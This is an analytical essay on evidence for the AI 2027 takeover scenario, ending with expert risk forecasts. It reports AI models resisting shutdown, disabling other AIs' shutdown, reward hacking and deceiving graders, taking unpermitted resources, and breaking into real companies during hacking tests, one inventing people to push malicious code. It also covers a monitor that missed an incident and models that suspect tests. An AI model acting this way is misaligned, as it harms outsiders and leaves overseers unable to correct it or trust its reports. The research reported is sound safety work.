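*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test from October 2026, found less resistance in newer models. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and gave the model being tested a way to check that the request was genuine. It tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, making 63,000 tests. The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent in conversations recorded from real developers. The highest failure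 rate was 11.7 per cent, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on one of the three sets.

Some models failed much more often when they had no way to check who had sent the request. On the same set of tasks, Qwen's failure rate rose to 47.5 per cent, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23 per cent. Some of this caution was sensible, because a model that stops for anybody is easy to control but can also be controlled by a stranger. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised requests to stop in files that the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed only one.

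The reasons models gave for carrying on were usually that the request looked suspicious, the task came first, or the work was almost done. In about half of the failures on one set of tasks, they gave no reason. Failures were rarest when the models were told that the team had cancelled the task, which fits the idea that they carry on for the sake of the task. Doubts about the sender can't explain all the failures, because in the developer conversations about three fifths of them came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. Some of these were probably harmless, since in nearly a fifth of all failures in those conversations the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

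### Cheating that spreads

*AI 2027* traces Agent-4's goals to training that rewards an AI for finishing tasks, whatever habits that encourages. A simple example of such a habit is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, such as by making a program pass its tests without doing the job.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published an experiment on whether a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks also starts to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' goals and sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated,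 but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

What a model learns from cheating therefore seems to depend on how it interprets the cheating. This supports one step in the takeover scenario, that rewarding one kind of bad behaviour can produce others. But the researchers had supplied the cheating tricks, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a desire for power. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training for ability had not caused Claude 4's blackmail. One reason was that their models' behaviour kept improving during the later stages of training.

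### Taking what belongs to others

An AI that covers the Earth with factories has to seek resources as well as its own survival. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested for both in ordinary office work. They gave ten models seven tasks, each with an approved way to finish and an unapproved shortcut. In one task, an agent running low on computing credits could take some from another team without permission. In another, the agent could interfere with the controls that were about to shut down its machine.

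The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also changed one condition at a time to see what made the difference:

| Change to the task | Effect on the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| The approved way no longer works | Up 15.7 percentage points |
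| The rules permit the shortcut | Up 6.2 points |
| The rules are vague | Up 4.8 points |
| Success is critical | No change |
| The shortcut is permitted but no longer useful | Down 7.6 points, compared with a useful one |

People often object that these experiments leave a model with no good options. This matters a great deal, since the rate in the first row rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210 when the approved way stopped working. In most cases, the model tried the approved way first. Even when the approved way failed, more than four fifths of runs didn't use the shortcut. GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished.

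The theory of instrumental goals predicts that a model is more likely to take resources when they are useful to it, and these results fit that prediction. But GLM-5.1 took only what the job required. An AI with the goal of expanding would have had reason to take more, since spare credits might be useful later.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) ran a cruder test in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placing models in a simulated grid world where they had to gather energy to stay alive. The models could also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. Nobody told them to survive. When two agents were side by side with little energy and no food left, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models attacked in half. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent, and GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared.

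These rates are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials per condition. They also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When it described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent, although Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. Because the samples may be so small and the models are older, the experiment mainly shows that scarcity doesn't push every model in the same direction.

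The agents' behavior when resources were plentiful is more relevant to the question of expansion. In a world with abundant food and no population limit, GPT-4o-mini agents multiplied exponentially without being told to. But reproduction was one of a handful of available actions, so using it didn't necessarily reflect a drive to spread. In a world limited to 60 agents, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly settled down once they had enough energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

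### Siding with other AIs

The race ending of *AI 2027* also needs AIs that prefer one another's company to human control. In a related test, computer scientists at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave models a job that would lead to another AI's shutdown, such as marking that AI's work. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all seven models sometimes protected the other AI, though nobody had suggested it. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal.

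The models also protected AIs they had a bad history with, but less often. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when another AI was present and in 1 per cent when it was alone.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know why the models did this. The models might have been playing a role, or applying a rule against harming people to AIs as well. The fictional company in the tests was called OpenBrain, like the one in *AI 2027*, which may have led some models to draw on stories about scheming AIs. The AIs they protected had not acted against people, so the results don't show that the models would join a plot against people.

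Models can also protect each other's values. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges whether another model had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no, because the model had refused to do work that involved political surveillance or experiments meant to distress AIs. When Claude Mythos Preview learned that the correct answer would help train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong answer 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent when the wrong answer would discourage refusals.

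Four other companies' models were wrong between 1 and 14 per cent of the time when the truth would discourage refusals. Lynch and colleagues chose cases that Claude models tend to care about, so this doesn't prove that other models are more honest. When judges could decline to answer, the Claude models mostly did, but some still gave false answers.

The same researchers set up a fictional AI laboratory where a model objected to an experiment on another AI. Most of the 12 models they tested interfered in at least some of their 20 runs, but nearly always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11.

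In these experiments, models defied people because they thought something was wrong, and in the surveillance cases they were partly defending other people. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart instead cooperate because each expects to get more of what it wants. Developers can't safely rely on a judge that lies for a good cause, but such a judge isn't indifferent to people.

### Fighting and making terms

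Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a better test of whether AIs with conflicting goals would make a deal. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others. Each soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work.

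Copies of older models usually fought until one locked the others out, or never resolved the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. In several, the three copies agreed to a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the software even though this meant abandoning their users' instructions. One copy looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

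This is a small version of the bargain in *AI 2027*, including the temptation to rig it. It suggests that capable models can invent ways to settle a conflict without anyone to enforce the settlement. But the copies came from the same model, the stakes were low, and in many of the truces the agents asked a human to step in. Ability also doesn't fully explain the truces, since the strongest models often locked their rivals out before making peace.

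Models can also cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. But in a repeated game where each agent could cooperate with the others or betray them, they all betrayed one another at the same moment and all lost by it.

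Identical models tend to make identical choices, which can help them coordinate but also leads them into the same mistakes. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to divide their requests between two options. When everyone in a group saw the same number in their instructions, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to one option and completed six of eight possible jobs. Nine groups completed all eight when each agent saw a different number.

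Agents working for different people have more trouble coordinating. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. It tested five models in 77 scenarios where users shared resources such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. With the shared budget, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single agent. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7 per cent.

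The reasons were mostly mundane. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In the personal-assistant scenarios, agents often placed a group's order before reading the messages about what people wanted.

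Merging two national AIs would take far more coordination than sharing a calendar, so these failures are some evidence against the smooth alliance in *AI 2027*. But the problems weren't hard to reduce. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader told to put the most valuable work first, and teams of four and eight then did better than the single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3.

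The comparison also gives people a real reason to replace several AIs with one. If one system really does waste less and cause fewer conflicts, the AIs in the story wouldn't need to make up an argument for Consensus-1.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that realises it is being tested might behave better. Lynch and colleagues report an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed the network activity that represented suspicion of being tested. The model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. That is much lower than the rates from 2025, but it means that a model that scores zero can still have some willingness to misbehave.

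Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse, if the model treats the situation as fiction where nothing matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly all of the secret sabotage in the fictional laboratory and also mentioned a possible test most often. But it secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't, so the suspicion it expressed made little obvious difference.

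More ordinary tasks help with this problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, and the model took the shortcut in one of those 11. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise a shutdown test when it came from a real developer's conversation. Neither method can detect a model that suspects a test and doesn't mention it.

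The wording of prompts is another reason to discount the most dramatic results. Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026, according to Kahn, that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal, and that businesses almost never use such language. Song replied that her team's prompts hadn't stressed any goal, yet the models still protected each other. Prompts that stress a goal therefore explain much of the early evidence on self-preservation, but not everything models have done since.

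### From one bad act to a lasting goal

A model that takes 500 credits or cancels one alert is very different from an AI whose goal is to fill a planet with factories. Such an AI would have to keep the same goal for years, across many different tasks, and keep seeking more after it had enough. Most of these experiments end when a task does, so they don't test whether a goal persists in this way. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning coherently against their users' interests.

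*AI 2027* predicts that AIs will develop a lasting desire to expand only after further training on long and difficult work, so the absence of that desire in today's models is only weak evidence against the scenario. Its absence is not evidence for the scenario either, and the more specific findings give the scenario little support. When the models of 2026 defied people, they mostly did so to finish a task, to protect another AI, or because they had a moral objection, and none of these motives requires an AI to regard people as worthless.

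A closer test would put a model in secure control of a growing simulated industry, among people who couldn't threaten it. Building on their land would be slightly cheaper than building elsewhere, and researchers could vary the difference. If the model left the people alone when building elsewhere added 1 per cent to the cost of a factory, but removed them when it added 10 per cent, the researchers would have a rough measure of how much weight it gave to human lives. They would still be unsure whether the model had recognised that the people were simulated, which could affect how it treated them.

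## What AI systems have done in real use

During security tests in 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real companies that had nothing to do with the tests. In these tests, developers ask a model to hack a practice network to find out how capable it is. Nobody had designed them to see how the models would treat outsiders, so they show what capable agents did to real people when a task got difficult, which the blackmail and shutdown experiments don't.

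### The break-ins

Anthropic assessed four incidents involving its own models in September. In each, testers told a Claude model that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, copied its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

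Anthropic now thinks it was too generous in July, when it said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. But when researchers showed the same evidence to other copies of the model, without the work that came before it, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers also reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real. Mythos 5 then admitted more readily that it might do harm, but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

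Anthropic blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The other models were less persistent than Mythos 5. An unreleased research model called off its attack once it identified the target as real, but it usually continued when researchers reran the episode. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised, and it attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

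In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking in a test of AI agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people who urged the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

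AISI's instructions partly caused the misbehavior, because in some runs they led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, AISI (2026) reports. These results make it hard to attribute the attacks to ignorance of the harm they would do. Models from other companies gave similar but less striking results.

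### Agents that found each other

The largest incident also took place in July, during a hacking exercise at OpenAI. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, investigated it with Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol.

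The agents' motive was to pass the exercise. Some had accidentally received impossible versions of it, and they soon found a way to generate the right answers without doing the work. They wrongly believed that the automatic marker would check how they had got those answers, so they tried to deceive it. Most of those who attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how the marker worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

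The incident is a small real example of instrumental convergence. Agents sought passwords, allies and control of other people's computers to get a pass mark, and the theory predicts similar steps for almost any goal. The impossible tasks also resemble Bostrom's paperclip examples, since an agent that can't finish its job properly has no obvious point to stop.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that might make them fail their own task, so that the others could learn something. This is closer to the collective in *AI 2027* than anything in Anthropic's four incidents, where each model worked alone. The agents also researched ways to falsify records of what they had done. But they were trying to fool the grader, and Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

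None of these investigations found a separate plan to gain power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and AISI concluded that its agents had been trying to complete the exercise. Models don't always write down what they are thinking, so these findings can't rule out a hidden plan. However, a model secretly preparing a takeover would have had good reason to avoid these break-ins, because they set off investigations and changes to training. These models behaved much less carefully than Agent-4 does in the story.

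### Ordinary work

Hacking exercises are unusual because the model is told to attack something. The security startup Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on more ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

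Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results from December 2026:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences suggest that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models. But the table covers publicly available models, whereas the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, as Agent-4 is in the story. Rates for agents working alone may also understate how often they cheat in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat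 had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated too.

Most of the evidence from everyday use consists of complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified user reports of agents misbehaving. It classes about 79 per cent as causing negligible or minor harm and 3.4 per cent as severe. The most common complaint is overeagerness. Nobody knows how many jobs agents completed without incident, so these reports can't establish how often agents misbehave.

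In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. This rating is the company's overall judgement, whereas Gray Swan's figures are frequencies. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the barriers around the model's workspace. Mythos 5.2 went outside that workspace less often than Mythos 5 had. It also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

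### Two ways to read the record

A pessimist can see the motive from *AI 2027* in these incidents. Consensus-1 kills people, and Mythos 5 tried to deceive a maintainer, because each had a goal and other people's interests didn't stop it. Neither acted out of malice. An agent that will deceive a stranger for something as trivial as solving one exercise gives that stranger's interests very little weight, at least while it works.

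However, this put the stranger's software at risk, and most people who would cheat a stranger would not kill one. The outsiders also had something the models were trying to use, whereas the people in the takeover scenario are merely in the way. And the models had been told to hack something, so their mistake was partly about which targets were allowed.

An optimist would call these correctable faults in systems that mostly behave well. In AISI's exercise, 112 of the 122 runs involved no such action. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no further break-ins as serious as the four it already knew about. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. More training on good conduct also reduced biased reasoning.

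I think most investigators would agree that the optimist's account fits present models better, but it depends on developers finding such faults before they cause serious harm.

That agreement is only a guess. The models' conduct varied greatly with their training and with the information they had about permission, which is a better reason to favour this account. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. One of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would also have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

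It is also unclear how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised they were being tested. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a separate AISI study of hacking tasks, all five models cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Lower rates also don't necessarily mean less harm. AISI warned that even at a constant rate of cheating, more capable models could do more damage and be harder to catch, The Decoder reports.

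### Whether present niceness is a guide

In November, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed over how well people should expect to be treated by future AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink them, and over how relevant it is that present AIs mostly seem nice. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) lists this among their important disagreements. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control to misaligned AIs unless the companies slow down substantially, but he told Patel that he doesn't think it likely that everyone will be dead in a couple of years. If he is right about the loss of control, people's survival would depend on how those AIs treat them.

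It is reasonable to take the good behavior of current models seriously. Developers will probably build stronger AIs partly with today's methods, which have produced models that usually help people and sometimes refuse to harm them. An AI in full control might spare people if it cared about them even slightly, so people could survive even if little of this good behavior carried over to stronger AIs.

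Present AIs work under people who can retrain or replace them, so their good behavior toward those people is weak evidence of how they would act with far more power. Their treatment of people who can neither help nor harm them would be better evidence. The companies and maintainers in the 2026 incidents were roughly in that position, and the models treated them badly. But those incidents involved a few models in unusual conditions, and agents often deal with strangers in everyday work without attacking anyone.

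No AI has yet controlled large-scale industry that people could not interfere with, so nobody has been able to observe directly how one would treat people if it did.

### Good behaviour that the story predicts

*AI 2027* also predicts that the most dangerous AIs will behave well until the killing starts, so good behaviour is only weak evidence against the scenario.

Suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to be loyal or to be a schemer waiting for a chance to take over. Suppose also that a loyal AI has a 95 per cent chance of a year without a serious incident, and a skilful schemer has a 90 per cent chance. After a clean year, the probability that the AI is loyal rises only from 50 to about 51 per cent (0.95/1.85). If a schemer were clumsy and had only a 30 per cent chance of a clean year, the same record would raise the probability of loyalty to 76 per cent (0.95/1.25).

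Good behaviour is most informative while AIs are still bad at hiding their intentions. Present models may be at that stage, since the agents in the 2026 incidents left plenty of evidence. A year of good behaviour from a model that couldn't have faked it might be more reassuring than a decade of it from a superintelligence.

Observation could contradict some of the scenario's predictions. It would count against the scenario's account of training if real models behaved better even in situations their developers hadn't trained them for, and where they had no reason to suspect a test. A fall in visible faults wouldn't be enough, because that happens in the story too. Agent-3 tells fewer lies as its training goes on, and the story leaves open whether it has become more honest or just better at lying. Its successor, Agent-4, turns out to be further from what its makers wanted.

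Developers could also look for the story's warning signs, such as Agent-4 performing better when its makers added noise. If researchers added noise to the models that now do much of their work and repeatedly found no hidden ability, that kind of sabotage would seem less likely. They could also check what agents do with spare computing power, passwords and contacts after a job ends. If an agent gives them up, it was probably using them for the job, but if it quietly keeps them, it may want them for something else.

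The growth of industry is easier to watch, because a million new robots a month would be hard to hide. If the world is making far fewer than that at the end of 2028, the story's timetable is wrong. People would then have more time, but they still wouldn't know what an AI would do once the robots existed.

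## What forecasters and researchers estimate

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares progress in 2025 with the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, which Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote. Across the quantities they could measure, they estimated that progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

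Individual results varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI would solve 85 per cent of the problems in a standard programming test, up from 72 per cent. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent. But OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Most of the story's descriptions were also accurate, including its account of personal-assistant agents that few people used. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked their own work, so their results call for some caution, but they published the individual scores, and 65 per cent is not a flattering result.

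In the story, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, the transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The METR report

By November 2026, a small team from METR had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, along with computing and staffing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

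The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analysed the test scores. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

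In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days later by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

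This was a large change in a short time. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had forecast an easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration the three forecasters now inferred from METR's figures.

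Progress can be at 75 per cent of the predicted pace and also five months ahead because the two figures measure different things. The first covers many measures, including test scores, revenue and computing power. The second covers only how much AI speeds up AI research, which was one of the measures running behind schedule when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 2025. If the true speed-up at Anthropic is closer to 1.4 than to 2, the case for 2027 is much weaker, but some of it remains, because the team also extended several other trends, and most of those pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

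The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, thinks they moved in the right direction but slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent.

All of this supports the early part of *AI 2027*, in which a company automates its own research, but it isn't direct evidence about the ending. AI could speed up research just as much whether or not it was loyal, and METR didn't measure how fast robots could build factories. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, although it found that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

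### What groups of experts have said

An estimate of AI risk may refer to superintelligence, takeover, mass death or extinction, so a survey's wording matters at least as much as its result.

In a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s, about half of those who answered a question on takeover by intelligent machines called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite this poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report their own from 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to say how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. On average, the 170 people who replied gave a probability of 18 per cent to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

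The groups behind that average gave very different estimates. People who had attended conferences on human-level AI gave 24 per cent, while those from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors gave 8 per cent. Only 29 of the 100 replied. The average therefore depended heavily on who was invited.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. It paid them for persuading each other. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent.

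Those figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and disease. The superforecasters' median estimate for AI alone was 0.38 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people in either group changed their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimates the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. The Institute's most recent panel answered questions about AI risk between 19 May and 10 June 2026. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures rise to 1 per cent and 10 per cent.

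The second pair of figures is closer to the situation in *AI 2027*, and 10 per cent is high for a typical expert's estimate. But it also covers disasters that most people would survive, and it includes people misusing AI as well as AI acting for itself. An expert's estimate of the chance of extinction in such a disaster can be no higher than their estimate for the disaster itself.

In a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is evidence of how worried they are, but it doesn't show how likely they think a takeover is, because someone could favour slowing down over a 1 per cent risk, a 50 per cent risk or job losses.

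### Why the forecasters and the specialists disagreed

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out where the disagreement came from. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to discuss it for eight weeks. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. The Institute reports that the worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

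Each side understood the other's arguments and could summarise them well. They also largely agreed that AI would become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work, and the worried group gave 88 per cent.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen once AI that capable existed. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the worried group's figures imply about a 23 per cent chance of catastrophe once it exists (0.20/0.88), and the sceptics' figures imply about 0.13 per cent (0.0012/0.9). These are medians from different questions, so the division isn't exact, but a gap of about 170 times is far too large for that to explain.

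The two groups disagreed partly about timing. The sceptics thought AI would take much longer to go from outperforming people at most work to being the main force that decides what happens in the world. Their median date for AI becoming that force was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. The groups also disagreed about how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult, and how well society would respond.

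The two groups reached these views from different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began with the extinction of many large animals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. Both starting points are sensible, and I can't see a neutral way to decide how much weight each deserves.

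The mix of participants may also have affected the estimates. In the 2022 tournament, about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a serious danger, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in human extinction.

Experts and superforecasters now nearly agree on when advanced AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in a panel from April and May 2026, experts' median year for AI that outperforms most professionals at office work was 2050, and superforecasters' was 2047. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as experts had. In the next panel, superforecasters gave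 a 70 per cent chance, and experts 62 per cent, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

But the sceptics of 2023 had already agreed about powerful AI, so closer agreement on dates doesn't show that the two sides now agree about extinction. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would. The break-ins of 2026 are roughly that kind of demonstration, but the panels answered before the break-ins happened.

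The panels may also underestimate how fast AI is improving. In April, experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

### Individual estimates from late 2026

In September, Semafor ran a warning from Paul Christiano under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The article quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano has separately put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, so he sees loss of control and extinction as very different events.

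Kokotajlo had a similar experience in November, when Patel introduced him as someone who believed that AI would probably kill everybody within a few years. Kokotajlo had to correct him, saying that he considered a loss of control probable, not everybody's death.

These are some of the positions people took between September and November, with the event each person was talking about:

| Person | Event | Period | Chance |
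|---|---|---|---|
| Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an explosion in AI research | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | The same | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
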